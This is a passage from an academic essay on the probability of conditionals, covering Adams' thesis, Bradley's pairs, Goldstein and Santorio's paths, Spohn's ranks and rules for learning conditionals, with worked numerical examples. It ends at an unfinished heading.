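Solving for p gives P(A and B)/P(A), which is P(B|A). For the die, a fair ticket costs a third of a dollar. In mathematics, a random quantity is an amount that depends on how things turn out. On this theory, a person's degree of belief in a conditional is the expected value of such a quantity.

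Sanfilippo, Gilio and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Probabilities of conditionals and previsions of iterated conditionals* that the refund depends on the person's own credences. Two people who disagree about the die therefore associate different quantities with the same sentence, so on this theory the sentence lacks the fixed content that de Finetti's three values gave it.

In return, this approach allows a more flexible "and". A bet on two conditionals together pays a dollar if both are true and nothing if either is false, and it returns the price if both antecedents are false. If one conditional is true and the other has a false antecedent, the bet pays, in dollars, the probability of the one with the false antecedent. "The die has six faces, and if it was low, it was a two" now has the same value as the conditional alone, 1/3, and the sentence about Lucy has the value 0. According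 to *Probabilistic inferences from conjoined to iterated conditionals* (2017), when at least one antecedent is true, Cooper's rule takes the lower of the values of the two material conditionals, while the newer rule takes the lower of the values of the conditionals themselves.

The sentence about John gets a probability of 0.45, which is 0.9 × 0.5. In this theory, the probabilities of two conditionals always multiply if their antecedents can't both be true.

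These theorists disagree about nested conditionals. Sanfilippo and colleagues keep the first line of Lewis's proof but reject import-export, which they think his next steps depend on. If the roll wasn't a two, a ticket on "if it was low, it was a two" is worth nothing at worlds 1 and 3 and a third of a dollar at worlds 4, 5 and 6, an average of 1/5 of a dollar. Lewis's first line then gives the correct total, 1/3, as it did with random sequences of rolls. But "if it wasn't a two, then if it was low, it was a two" also gets a value of 1/5, the figure that made Bob's way of updating look absurd. McGee keeps import-export, which gives this nested conditional a value of 0, and gives up the ratio formula where conditionals are involved.

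The theory does allow conditionals to occur anywhere inside other conditionals. Castronovo, Pfeifer and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Probabilistic Weak Contraposition*, use it to study the step from "if A, B" to "if not B, not A". This step is not valid in Adams' logic. For example, a student who studies hard will normally pass, but one who failed may have studied hard for an exceptionally difficult exam. The paper shows that the inference becomes informative if we also know the probability of "not B". If P(B|A) is x and P(not B) is y, then P(not A|not B) is at least (x + y − 1)/(xy) when x + y is more than 1. If x and y are both 0.9, the conclusion has a probability of at least about 0.99. The same limits are proved to apply when A and B are themselves conditionals.

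### The werewolf and the urns

Mark Lance devised the best-known counterexample to the rule that the probabilities multiply. In it, a werewolf tossed a coin to decide whether to visit Jones's neighbourhood, where it would kill anyone outdoors. Jones was as likely to stay in as to go out, and if he went out, he was as likely to use the front door as the back. How probable is it that if he went out the front he died, and if he went out the back he died?

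Each conditional has a probability of 1/2. Both seem to depend only on whether the werewolf came, so Lance thinks their conjunction also has a probability of 1/2. The refund theory gives 1/4. There are eight equally likely cases. In four of them Jones stayed in, and a bet on the conjunction returns its price. In the other four he went out by one of the two doors and either lived or died. The bet pays 50 cents in the two cases where he died and nothing in the two where he lived, so a fair price is 25 cents. *Conjunction of Conditional Events and T-norms* (2019) proves that, within this theory, no other price is coherent for two conditionals with the same consequent and incompatible antecedents.

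The mismatch is worse in an example with two urns, one holding only red balls and the other only white, where nobody knows which is which. Someone has drawn a ball from an urn chosen at random. "If it came from the left urn, it was red, and if it came from the right urn, it was red" seems certainly wrong, because only one urn holds red balls. The theory again gives 1/4. Cooper's rule gives 1/2 in both examples, which is right for the werewolf but further off than 1/4 for the urns.

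The two examples have the same structure in these theories. If we consider only the cases in which Jones went out, there are four equally likely combinations of front or back door and dead or alive. The ball example also has four equally likely combinations, of left or right urn and red or white ball. Any method that relies only on these probabilities must give both sentences the same answer, so it can't give 1/2 for one and 0 for the other. The examples differ in what would have happened if Jones had used the other door, or if the ball had come from the other urn.

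Sanfilippo and colleagues answer the general complaint that multiplying probabilities treats two conditionals as independent. They reply that the product shows only that the two quantities are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. For example, if Jones went out the front and died, the bet about the back door must be a refund, so we can sometimes infer the value of one bet from the value of the other. Their reply corrects the description of the calculation, but the result is still 1/4.

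Cantwell has a stronger reply. He proves that anyone who accepts Lance's answer must give up either Adams' thesis for some simple conditionals or the rule that the probabilities of incompatible sentences add. The sentence "if Jones didn't go out the back and die, he went out the front and lived" shows why.

1. The antecedent rules out one of the eight cases, and the consequent is true in one of the other seven. By Adams' thesis, the conditional has a probability of 1/7.
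2. Adams' thesis also makes a conditional independent of its antecedent, so its probability is still 1/7 given that Jones did go out the back and die.
3. The conditional entails "if he went out the front, he lived".
4. So there is a probability of at least 1/8 × 1/7 = 1/56 that the conditional about the back door is true and the one about the front door is false.
5. Each conditional has a probability of 1/2, so the probability that both are true must be less than 1/2.

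The same reasoning rules out an answer of 0 for the urns.

Cantwell suggests that people who agree with Lance are reading the conditionals causally, as if they were about what would have happened. Good but inconclusive evidence that Jones is alive makes us less confident that if he went out the front, he died, but it needn't make us as doubtful that he would have died if he had gone out. Lance's argument that both conditionals depend only on the werewolf works for claims about what would have happened, whatever evidence we have. The causal reading also gives 0 for the urns, since exactly one of them would have produced a red ball.

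This reply doesn't cover Edgington's example about a fair coin: "If it's first tossed at noon, it will land heads, and if it's first tossed at one, it will land heads." The times are only for illustration. Edgington thinks the probability is 1/2, and the refund theory again gives 1/4. Cantwell accepts that there is no causal reading here and that Edgington's answer is appealing. But there are four such sentences, one for each combination of heads and tails at the two times. They seem equally likely and mutually exclusive, and one of them must be right, so each should have a probability of 1/4. Followers of Cooper can deny that the four are mutually exclusive. If the first toss is at noon and lands heads, then by Cooper's rule "heads at noon, heads at one" and "heads at noon, tails at one" are both true.

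## Can pairs or sequences of worlds do the work of a proposition?

Suppose Maria had a fair coin and may have tossed it, but in fact didn't. De Finetti would call the sentence "If Maria tossed the coin, it landed heads" void, and a contextualist would say that its truth depends on who is speaking. Bradley holds that the sentence is true or false, but that the facts about Maria and her coin don't settle which. On his view, its truth depends on both the actual world and the world that would be actual if she had tossed the coin. Theories of this kind keep truth values for conditionals, along with the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not", but deny that a conditional is true or false at each single world.

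### Bradley's pairs

Bradley starts from two kinds of uncertainty, about which world is actual and about how things stand under a supposition. He represents each possibility by an ordered pair of worlds. The first is the actual world, and the second is the world that would be actual if A were true, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the potential A-world.

For the coin we need three worlds: Maria tossed heads, she tossed tails, or she didn't toss. If she did toss the coin, the actual world is also the potential world. Only the no-toss world leaves the potential world open, so there are four pairs. Suppose the probability that she tossed the coin is 1/2:

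| Actual world | Potential world | "If she tossed it, it landed heads" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | true | 1/4 |
| tails | tails | false | 1/4 |
| no toss | heads | true | 1/4 |
| no toss | tails | false | 1/4 |

The truth of "she tossed it" depends only on the first member of a pair, and the truth of the conditional depends only on the second. We can combine both kinds of sentence using the same operations we used for sets of worlds. For example, the negation of a sentence is true at all the pairs where the sentence is false. The denial of "if she tossed it, it landed heads" is then true at the same pairs as "if she tossed it, it landed tails", which fits the way people usually deny conditionals.

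The first two probabilities in the table come from the fair coin. The last two come from a rule Bradley calls Restricted Independence, under which A → B has the same probability given A as given not A. Adams' thesis follows in three steps.

1. If A is true, the potential world is the actual one, so P(A → B|A) = P(B|A).
2. By the rule, P(A → B|not A) = P(B|A) as well.
3. Pairs obey the ordinary laws of probability, so P(A → B) = P(A)·P(B|A) + P(not A)·P(B|A) = P(B|A).

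If the coin had been biased, with an 80% chance of heads, the rule would have divided the no-toss half into 0.4 and 0.1.

This rule is weaker than the refund theory's, which gives a conditional the value P(B|A) at every world where A is false. Bradley requires this value only on average across those worlds. Suppose we know that Maria's coin has either two heads or two tails, and that each is equally likely whether or not she tossed it. "If she tossed it, it landed heads" should have the value 0 at a world where the coin has two tails and she didn't toss it, and 1 at a world where it has two heads and she didn't toss it. The refund theory gives it 1/2 at both.

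The rule causes trouble when the toss is evidence about the coin. In Boylan and Mandelkern's example, Ginger leaves a coin unflipped only if it has two heads. If two heads were enough to make "if she flipped it, it landed heads" true, the conditional would be certain given no flip, but only 50% probable given a flip. Bradley can reply that there are two ways to suppose a flip. We can suppose that, contrary to fact, Ginger had flipped this coin, in which case we still assume it has two heads. Or we can suppose that she did flip a coin, and then we should also suppose that it may well have been a different one. The rule applies to the second kind of supposition, which goes with indicative conditionals, so the "potential" world for an indicative is not always what would have happened.

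### Learning that she didn't toss heads

Suppose we now learn only that Maria did not both toss the coin and get heads. If we conditionalize, we remove the first pair and give each of the other three a probability of 1/3. The conditional is still true at the pair of no toss and heads, so its probability is 1/3. But the probability of heads given a toss is now 0. Conditionalization has also broken Bradley's rule, since the conditional has a probability of 0 given a toss and 1/2 given no toss.

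Bradley concludes that conditionalization is the wrong way to revise a belief in a conditional. To keep to his rule, we can conditionalize on the facts alone, which gives tails 1/3 and no toss 2/3, and then divide the no-toss share again. All of that share goes to the pair of no toss and tails, so the conditional has a probability of 0. Alice handled the news that the die hadn't shown a two in the same way. It was hard to see in her case why a conditional should be exempt from the usual rule for learning. The pairs suggest that it is exempt because their second members represent what a person judges under a supposition, and she has to work this out again when her beliefs about the facts change.

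A sceptic might rewrite Lewis's proof with "pair" in place of "world". Bradley answers that the proof would then need probability functions that his rule excludes. He says the orthodox view counts every probability function on sets of worlds as a possible state of belief, whereas he counts a probability function on sets of pairs only if it satisfies the rule. So the rule blocks the proofs, and the pairs only let Bradley state it. He is still rejecting closure, but with better motivation than van Fraassen, because he doesn't have to deny that someone could learn that the roll wasn't a two.

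### Two suppositions at once

A sentence with two antecedents needs triples, with one potential world for each antecedent. The example of the two urns shows what they add. In Bradley's version, one of the urns holds a prize, and a contestant is about to pick one of them. Four cases are equally likely:

| What she actually does | If she picks left | If she picks right |
|---|---|---|
| picks left and wins | she wins | she loses |
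| picks left and loses | she loses | she wins |
| picks right and wins | she loses | she wins |
| picks right and loses | she wins | she loses |

Each conditional about winning is true in two rows, so each has a probability of 1/2. No row makes both true, so "if she picks left she'll win, and if she picks right she'll win" has a probability of 0, whereas the refund theory gave it 1/4. In the werewolf case, the two potential worlds are positively rather than negatively correlated, so the conjunction can have a probability of 1/2.

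Cantwell's argument about the werewolf seemed to rule out both answers. Applied to the contestant, it relies on the inference from "if it isn't the case that she picks right and wins, she picks left and wins" to "if she picks left, she'll win". When she picks right and wins, Bradley's rule still gives the first conditional a probability of 1/3, though the second is certainly false. His model allows this because, unlike Stalnaker's logic, it doesn't tie the potential world for one supposition to the potential world for another. The inference that fails is the cautious form of strengthening the antecedent. Its failure is a real drawback, since the inference looks good and passes Adams' test for simple conditionals.

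Because triples obey the ordinary laws of probability, they also limit the probability of a conjunction. If each half of John's plan for the beach and the museum were 90% likely, the whole would have to be between 80% and 90% likely. This range seems right for John, but the same laws rule out the conjunctions that Ciardelli and Ommundsen describe, which are more probable than one of their parts.

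### Paths

A language with many conditionals needs a potential world for every antecedent. Goldstein and Santorio (2021), in *Probability for epistemic modalities*, get them all from one ordering of a person's live worlds, which they call a path. The first world on a path represents the actual world. To evaluate "if A, B", we delete the worlds where A is false and check whether B is true at the first one left. Van Fraassen's random sequences work similarly, but they are infinite and repeat worlds, while a path contains each live world once.

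Suppose a loaded die has shown a one, a two or a three, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The probability of a path is the probability of its first world, times the probability of its second world given that the first isn't actual, and so on. The path 1, 2, 3 therefore has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1, or 1/3.

| Path | Probability | Path without the one |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | 2, 3 |
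| 1, 3, 2 | 1/6 | 3, 2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1/4 | 2, 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1/12 | 2, 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1/10 | 3, 2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1/15 | 3, 2 |

"If it wasn't a three, it was a one" is true on the paths where the one comes before the two. Their probabilities add up to 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/10 = 3/5, which is also the probability of a one given that it wasn't a three.

Now we learn that it wasn't a one. Conditionalizing would remove only the paths that begin with a one. The path 3, 1, 2 would remain with a probability of 1/5, so we would have a credence of 1/5 that if it wasn't a three, it was a one. Goldstein and Santorio replace conditionalization with hyperconditionalization, which deletes the one from every path and gives the path's probability to the shortened path. The path 2, 3 gets 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/12 = 2/3, the path 3, 2 gets 1/3, and the conditional is false on both. Goldstein and Santorio prove that we always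 get the same result by conditionalizing our credences in the worlds and then building new paths from them, so nothing changes in how we learn ordinary facts. Goldstein (2021) says that conditionalizing can make a rational person irrational, and proposes another replacement for it.

On Goldstein and Santorio's theory, a conditional keeps its meaning when we learn something, and Adams' thesis still holds afterwards. Suppose an ordinary die has been rolled and covered. "If it wasn't a two or a four, it was a six" has a probability of 1/4, and it should become certain when we learn that the roll was even. But if A is "the roll was even" and B is the conditional, the ratio P(A and B)/P(A) is only 1/2. Fusco and Mandelkern's lecture notes *Day 4* (2024) use this case to separate three quantities: the probability of "if A, B", the credence we should have in B after learning A, and the ratio. Philosophers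 have usually wanted all three to be equal. Goldstein and Santorio's theory always keeps the first two equal, but the ratio is guaranteed to match them only when A and B contain no conditionals or words like "might".

The theory also has awkward consequences. Supposing or learning a conditional has the same effect as supposing or learning the material conditional. When the friend who has looked under the cup says "if it was low, it was a two", the listener's credence in a low roll still drops from 1/2 to 1/4. Gibbard's "if it broke if it was dropped, it was fragile" still has a probability of about 53% in the shop with 100 cups. On the simplest version of the theory, "the die didn't land on six, and it might have landed on six" has a probability of 5/6, though nobody could sensibly say it. Goldstein and Santorio reply that a highly probable sentence need not be assertable, and that one could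 combine their approach with a different account of "might".

Paths also give the contestant's conjunction a probability of 1/4. Her credences in the four worlds fix the probability of every path, and in a random ordering of those worlds, which left-urn world comes first is independent of which right-urn world comes first. Bradley's triples get the right answer because they can represent an opinion about how the two suppositions are related, in this case that she would win with exactly one of the urns.

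### Plans for learning

The theories so far leave unclear what the later worlds in a sequence stand for. Khoo (2022) argues in *The Meaning of If* that conditionals communicate how we are disposed to infer and don't represent the world. On this view, the first world in a sequence is the actual one, and the rest form a plan for what to conclude if we have to rule out the earlier ones.

Each of Khoo's contents determines an ordinary proposition, but many different contents determine the same one. The review of *The Meaning of If* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives an example of two contents that leave open only worlds 1 and 2, and so determine the same proposition. In one, world 3 always comes before world 4, and in the other it always comes after. Someone who had to give up worlds 1 and 2 would conclude that world 3 was actual if they accepted the first content, and world 4 if they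 accepted the second.

Khoo uses this to solve a puzzle about learning. Learning that Alia is in Lisbon or Porto seems to tell us at least as much as learning that if she isn't in Lisbon, she's in Porto. Yet on most theories the conditional is stronger than the disjunction, so learning the conditional should rule out more possibilities. Khoo replies that it rules out more sequences but no more worlds. A person's outright beliefs about the facts then determine which conditionals she believes outright, as long as she thinks their antecedents are possible.

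The reviewer doubts that we understand these dispositions independently of conditionals. Accepting "If my business partner were cheating me, I would never find out" doesn't dispose us to believe the second half when we come to believe the first, which is the same problem Lewis's example about Reagan raises. If the relevant disposition is just whatever we have when we accept a conditional, it can't explain what accepting one is.

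Ciardelli and Ommundsen object that Khoo's theory assigns the wrong probabilities to nested conditionals. Khoo applies the usual upper limit on conditional probabilities even to conditionals, so "if it was low, it was a two" has a probability of at most 2/3 given that a die roll was even, when it should be certain. He can keep this limit only by giving up Adams' thesis for nested conditionals.

The objection is decisive if that figure is meant to be our confidence after learning that the roll was even, but it may not be meant that way. The same ratio is 5/9 on Goldstein and Santorio's paths, but they don't use it to model learning, and deleting the odd worlds from every path gives the right answer, 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Khoo also denies that conditional beliefs change by conditionalization, so he may have a similar reply.

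### Is such a content a proposition?

A set of pairs is not a proposition in the sense we started with, because it doesn't make the conditional true or false at the no-toss world by itself. Some more familiar contents aren't propositions in that sense either. Two people in the same world can both think "I am thirsty now" when only one of them is right. Lewis represented such thoughts with triples of a world, an individual and a time. Gibbard used pairs of a world and a set of norms to represent moral and other normative judgements. Bacon argues that sets of worlds can't represent vague thoughts either, but he still calls the contents of those thoughts propositions and regards the name as a verbal matter.

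The comparison with "I" and "now" is imperfect. Once we know which world is actual, who is thinking and when, we can say whether a thought containing those words is true. But we could know everything about Maria and her coin and still not know which potential world to pair with the actual one.

Sarah Moss treats the content of a probability judgement as a set of probability spaces. "It's probably raining" could correspond to the spaces that make rain more likely than not. Goldstein (2017), in *Triviality results for probabilistic modals*, proves that such sentences can't have sets of worlds as their meanings if believing "probably p" is simply having a high credence in p. On Moss's approach, we could represent the belief that Bob is home if Ann is out as the set of spaces in which Bob is likely to be home given that Ann is out. But this mostly redescribes the state of mind we wanted to explain.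 With pairs and paths, we can also say when a conditional is true, combine it with other sentences and test whether arguments preserve truth.

Part of the disagreement is about words. We could call the four pairs "worlds" and any set of them a "proposition", so long as we kept Bradley's rule. Ciardelli and Ommundsen prefer to say that supposing is ordinary conditionalization on worlds, and that the probabilities of conditionals follow from the result. They point out that this is compatible with Goldstein and Santorio's theory, and that whether to call the ratio or the restricted credence "conditional probability" is a matter of terminology.

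But whether there is a fact about which pair is correct is a substantive question, and Bradley leaves it open. A realist can treat the potential world as a further feature of reality, while an anti-realist can say that it depends on how the believer forms opinions. The coin gives us a reason to prefer the anti-realist reading. Suppose that Maria didn't toss it and that the potential world is one where it landed heads. If we learn only the truth that she didn't toss heads, Bradley's rule lowers our credence in the correct pair from 1/4 to 0, so we become certain that a true conditional is false. Conditionalizing on a true proposition can never do this. The rule would therefore be a bad way to find out about a further fact, but it is the right one for working out what to think about the coin on the supposition that Maria tossed it.

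## How can a model of belief hold conditionals as separate pieces of knowledge?

If a potential world only reflects how a person judges one thing on the supposition of another, a model of belief can record that judgement directly. "Bob is home if Ann is out" is then an entry relating two propositions, and a person can change it while keeping her other opinions. Ordinary probability functions already contain such entries.

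### Three numbers

Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that Ann is out. She is 80% confident that Bob is home if Ann is out, and 30% confident that he is home if Ann is in. As Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019), in *Learning From Conditionals*, note, the three numbers P(A), P(B|A) and P(B|not A) fix all her credences about A and B:

| | Bob is home | Bob is not home |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is out | 0.40 | 0.10 |
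| Ann is in | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Any three values between 0 and 1 would also give consistent credences, so the probability that Ann is out does not limit the probability that Bob is home if she is out. The probability of the material conditional, here 0.9, cannot be chosen independently, because P(A) and P(B|A) determine it.

Now she hears what may be Ann's car leaving, and P(A) rises to 0.9. Under Jeffrey's rule, both conditional credences stay the same, so

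P(B) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75.

Her credence that Bob is home has risen from 0.55 to 0.75, and she is still 80% confident that he is home if Ann is out. But the probability of the material conditional has fallen from 0.9 to 0.82.

If a friend instead persuades her that Bob nearly always stays in when Ann goes out, P(B|A) may rise to 0.95 while P(A) stays at 0.5. Dietrich, List and Bradley (2012), in *A Joint Characterization of Belief Revision Rules*, treat changes in P(A) and changes in P(B|A) as complementary. A person can reach any new state of belief that rules nothing out by changing her credences in A and not A, and her credences given each of them, in either order. Bradley (2005), in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, argues that a change in conditional belief can be basic, meaning that we can't always explain it as the result of learning some fact.

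Some evidence changes conditional credences. Someone who sees Bob's bicycle outside the house should become more confident that he is home if Ann is out. Jeffrey's rule applies only when the evidence bears on A and not on the connection between A and B. So a conditional belief is separate in the sense that it can, but need not, stay the same when P(A) changes.

Free variation concerns only the antecedent and the consequent. It is different from the claim that a conditional proposition is probabilistically independent of its antecedent, which concerns a third proposition. We have seen that no fixed proposition satisfies that claim in every state of belief. In the table, no combination of the four cells adds up to 0.8, so no proposition about where Ann and Bob are has the probability of her conditional belief.

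### Same beliefs, different revisions

All-or-nothing conditional beliefs can also differ between people with the same plain beliefs. Suppose Kim and Lee both believe that Ann and Bob are at home, and that the couple always go out together. Kim and Lee then learn that Ann is out. Kim gives up the belief that the couple always go out together, and still believes that Bob is home. Lee keeps that belief and concludes that Bob is out too.

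Before the news, Kim and Lee accepted exactly the same plain sentences. They even agreed about the material conditionals, since both believed that Ann was in. But Kim believed that Bob was home if Ann was out, and Lee believed the opposite. A further plain belief, perhaps about how reliable the couple's habits are, might not explain the difference, because Kim and Lee could share that belief too and differ over whether to give it up.

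Some theorists have proposed that when a person's beliefs conflict, they should keep those of the form "if p, q", because people often state laws this way. *On the epistemic entrenchment of different types of knowledge expressed as conditionals* (Elio, 1996) tested whether people do this. Participants read a conditional, a second statement, and a conclusion that followed from the two. They then learned that the conclusion was false, and chose whether to give up the conditional, give up the second statement, or become uncertain about both. Earlier work with this method had found that people gave up the conditional more often than the other statement. Elio found that their choices also depended on whether the conditional expressed a cause, a definition or a promise. A model therefore can't predict how people will revise their beliefs from the form of the sentences they accept alone.

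### Conditional probability as the starting point

Hájek proposes taking conditional probability as basic and explaining unconditional probability as probability given something that is certain anyway. This reverses the order in the ratio formula, which calculates P(B|A) from credences in plain propositions and so may suggest that conditional credences are not separate. On his proposal, the formula is a constraint that requires P(B|A) to equal P(A and B)/P(A) only when P(A and B) and P(A) both have exact values and P(A) is above 0.

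A conditional probability can't be calculated as a ratio of unconditional probabilities when the antecedent has probability 0. Suppose a spinning pointer can stop anywhere on a clock face. The chance that it stops exactly at three or exactly at nine is 0, so the ratio is 0/0. But on the supposition that it stopped at one of these points, three seems as likely as nine. The ratio is also unavailable when the antecedent has no assigned probability. Someone deciding whether to walk to work may not have assigned any probability to walking, and still be 90% confident that she will be late if she does.

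This approach suits the listener who is certain that the covered die shows a high number. She can still have a credence of 1/3 that it is a two if it is low, and the model stores this number because it can't derive it from her other credences. The drawback is that when P(A) is 0, she can't use the ratio formula to work out which conditional credences fit her other opinions.

### Ranks

Spohn thinks that probability is the wrong tool for plain belief. A person who believes each of two things should believe both together, but two highly probable propositions may have a conjunction that is much less probable. His ranking functions instead give each world a whole number that measures how firmly the person disbelieves it. A world she doesn't disbelieve has rank 0, and there must be at least one such world. The rank of a proposition is the lowest rank of any world where it is true. She believes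 a proposition if its negation has a rank above 0. Conditional ranks come from subtraction:

rank of B given A = rank of "A and B" − rank of A.

She believes B given A if "not B" has a rank above 0 given A. The standard example is a bird called Tweety:

| Tweety is | Rank |
|---|---|
| a flying bird, not a penguin | 0 |
| a non-flying bird, not a penguin | 1 |
| a non-flying penguin | 1 |
| a flying penguin | 2 |

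Someone with these ranks believes that Tweety flies and isn't a penguin, because only the first case has rank 0. "Tweety is a penguin" has rank 1. Given that Tweety is a penguin, "Tweety flies" has rank 2 − 1 = 1, and "Tweety doesn't fly" has rank 1 − 1 = 0. So she believes that if Tweety is a penguin, it doesn't fly. If we swapped the ranks of the two penguin cases, her plain beliefs would stay the same, because they depend only on which cases have rank 0. But this conditional belief depends on the higher ranks, so she would now believe that Tweety flies even if it is a penguin.

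We can measure how firmly someone believes a proposition by the rank of its negation. Spohn then derives a simple relation to the material conditional:

firmness of B given A = firmness of A ⊃ B − firmness of "not A".

The person in the example believes "penguin ⊃ flies" with firmness 1 and "penguin ⊃ doesn't fly" with firmness 2. She also believes with firmness 1 that Tweety isn't a penguin. Subtracting that 1 from each firmness leaves 0 for the first conditional and 1 for the second, so she holds only the second as a conditional belief. If she didn't believe that Tweety isn't a penguin, there would be nothing to subtract, and she would believe each conditional exactly when she believed the corresponding material conditional. Spohn uses this to explain why the material reading seems right when people regard the antecedent as a real possibility.

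He also criticizes the AGM theory of revision because it specifies what a person should accept after learning A, but not how she should revise her beliefs again after that. Ranks can be revised repeatedly by a rule like Jeffrey's. Suppose she learns from a good but fallible source that Tweety is a penguin. She lowers the two cases where Tweety is a penguin by 1, to ranks 0 and 1, and raises the two where it isn't by, say, 2, to ranks 2 and 3. She now believes that Tweety doesn't fly. But the difference in rank within each pair hasn't changed, so if she later learns that Tweety isn't a penguin, she will again believe that it flies.

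### Rules with exceptions

Spohn takes a person's ranks as given. In computer science, Goldszmidt and Pearl (1996), in *Qualitative Probabilities for Default Reasoning*, calculate them from a list of default rules, which are conditionals that allow exceptions:

- Birds fly.
- Penguins are birds.
- Penguins don't fly.

If we read these rules as material conditionals about every animal, they imply that there are no penguins, since a penguin would have to both fly and not fly. Adding that Tweety is a penguin would then make the list contradictory. The rules allow for penguins if we read them as defaults. The method sorts the rules by finding those that some possible case can satisfy without breaking any other rule.

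1. A flying bird that isn't a penguin satisfies "birds fly" and breaks nothing, so this rule goes on level 0. The other two rules have to wait. A penguin that is a bird breaks "penguins don't fly" if it flies and "birds fly" if it doesn't, and a penguin that isn't a bird breaks "penguins are birds".
2. We set "birds fly" aside. A non-flying penguin that is a bird now satisfies both remaining rules, so they go on level 1.
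3. A case that breaks no rule gets rank 0. Any other case gets a rank one higher than the highest level of any rule it breaks.

A non-flying bird breaks only the rule "birds fly", whether or not it is a penguin, so it gets rank 1. A flying penguin breaks a level-1 rule, so it gets rank 2. These ranks, which are the ones in the table, make the rule about penguins override the rule about birds without anyone having to specify this priority.

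Each rule is a separate item that we can add or remove. If we delete "penguins don't fly", the two remaining rules both go on level 0, and we should then expect Tweety to fly even if it is a penguin. But the method can be too cautious. Suppose we add "birds have wings" to the original three rules, where it goes on level 0. A non-flying penguin has rank 1 because it breaks "birds fly", and its rank is the same whether or not it has wings. We therefore can't conclude that penguins have wings, although being unable to fly is no reason to think that a bird lacks them.

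### Learning a conditional

If conditional beliefs are separate items, a person should be able to acquire one by hearing a conditional. Eva and colleagues argue that standard probability theory already covers the case where she takes "if A, B" to be certain. She must raise P(B|A) to 1, which means lowering P(A and not B) to 0. This is the same as learning A ⊃ B, so she should conditionalize on it. Doing so makes A less probable, unless she was already certain of A, or of B given A. In the example with Ann and Bob, P(A) falls from 0.5 to 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. Eva and colleagues find this reasonable because the conditional has ruled out one way A could be true.

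Igor Douven and Richard Dietz published a case in which this seems wrong. Harry is surprised to see Sue buying a ski outfit. He thinks she probably failed a recent exam. Then a friend tells him that Sue's father will take her skiing if she passed. Harry remembers the outfit and becomes more confident that she passed. Eva and colleagues reply that Harry has learned both the conditional and the fact about the outfit. They argue that, on plausible assumptions, conditionalizing on both makes it more likely that she passed than he thought at the start.

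A numerical example shows why this reply isn't enough. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely cases, and Sue passed in 3,000 of them. Her father takes her skiing in 300 of these, and never if she failed. She buys an outfit in 90% of the cases with a trip and in 5% of the others. She therefore buys one in 270 cases in which she passed and will go skiing, 135 in which she passed and won't, and 350 in which she failed. Seeing the outfit raises Harry's credence that she passed from 30% to 405/755, or about 54%. Conditionalizing on the material conditional then lowers it to 270/620, or about 44%. This is still above 30%, but hearing the conditional has made him less confident that she passed. If he had heard the conditional before seeing the outfit, his credence would first have dropped to 300/7,300, or about 4%, just because her father had planned a reward.

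Bradley proposed another rule for learning a conditional, called Adams conditionalization. It sets P(B|A) to its new value and leaves unchanged P(A) and all credences given "A and B", "A and not B", and "not A". If Harry hears the conditional first, he still thinks it 30% likely that Sue passed, but he now expects a trip in all 3,000 cases where she passed. She would buy an outfit in 2,700 of them, and in 350 of the cases where she failed. When he then takes the outfit into account, his credence that she passed rises to 2,700/3,050, or about 89%. This fits the story if Harry considers the outfit only after hearing the conditional. But if the outfit has already raised his credence to 54%, the rule leaves it there, so the result depends on the order in which he learns things.

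In a handout, McNamara (2024) asks why people should learn indicative conditionals as if they were material conditionals, when almost everyone agrees that they are not. McNamara adds that the material rule doesn't extend easily to uncertain learning. Van Fraassen's case of a lost soldier, Judy Benjamin, shows the difficulty. She hears that if she is in Red Territory, the odds are three to one that she is in the Second Company Area, which doesn't rule out any place. If she initially thought she was equally likely to be in either half of either territory, Adams conditionalization gives 3/8 to the Second Company Area and 1/8 to the other half of Red Territory, so she is still 50% confident that she is in Red Territory.

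Eva and her colleagues offer a different rule for conditionals that aren't certain. Learning "If A, then B" makes A more probable if the person already thought B more likely than not, and less probable if she thought B unlikely. Günther and Trpin (2022), in *Bayesians Still Don't Learn from Conditionals*, object with a story about a man who expects his friend Laura to do a rain dance tomorrow. He hears, "If it is sunny tomorrow, Laura will do a rain dance." According to the rule, he should become more confident that it will be sunny, but whether she dances is clearly no evidence about the weather.

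Adams conditionalization doesn't fit every case either. In an example of Edgington's, a coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails, and either way there is a 50% chance that someone flipped it. We learn that if someone flipped it, it landed heads. The material rule removes one of four equally likely cases, which raises the probability that the coin has two heads to 2/3. Adams conditionalization raises it to 3/4. But surely we should conclude that the coin has two heads. Égré and colleagues, whose theory endorses the material rule, reply that the speaker most likely knows which coin it is, so we learn more than the conditional itself. If the speaker knew only that the coin hadn't landed tails, perhaps without knowing whether anyone had flipped it, we shouldn't be certain that it has two heads. *Learning conditionals*, a reply to Khoo, similarly defends ordinary conditionalization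 by appealing to norms of assertion and belief.

That reply seems right about the coin. The hearer needs to work out why the speaker has the conditional belief, and she can't do this with any rule whose only input is the new value of P(B|A).

None of these rules completely fits the results of experiments on testimony either. In *Conditionals and testimony* (2020), Collins, Krzyżanowska and colleagues ran ten experiments on how people's judgements change when someone asserts a conditional. Some participants only imagined being at a car dealership, while others also read that one or more people there had said, "If a car on this lot is a Mercedes, then it's black." Reading the conditional reliably raised the probability participants gave to a car being black given that it was a Mercedes. It had no reliable effect on the probability they gave to a car being a Mercedes, or to a car being black.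 In a similar task about patients with malaria, the conditional probability rose more when the speaker was a professor of medicine than when the speaker was a medical student.

The results were different when the antecedent was initially improbable. For example, participants thought a student at a liberal arts college was more likely to be majoring in astrophysics after hearing that, if she was majoring in astrophysics, she was working late in the library. Perhaps people assume that a speaker wouldn't mention an unlikely possibility without some reason to think it might be true. When the antecedent was probable, its probability fell after several people had asserted the conditional, but did not reliably fall after a single assertion. The material rule can't explain the rise for improbable antecedents. Adams conditionalization explains why the probability of the antecedent usually stayed the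 same, but not why it sometimes changed. It also predicts that the consequent becomes more probable, though this effect may often be too small to detect.

### Could the items still be propositions?

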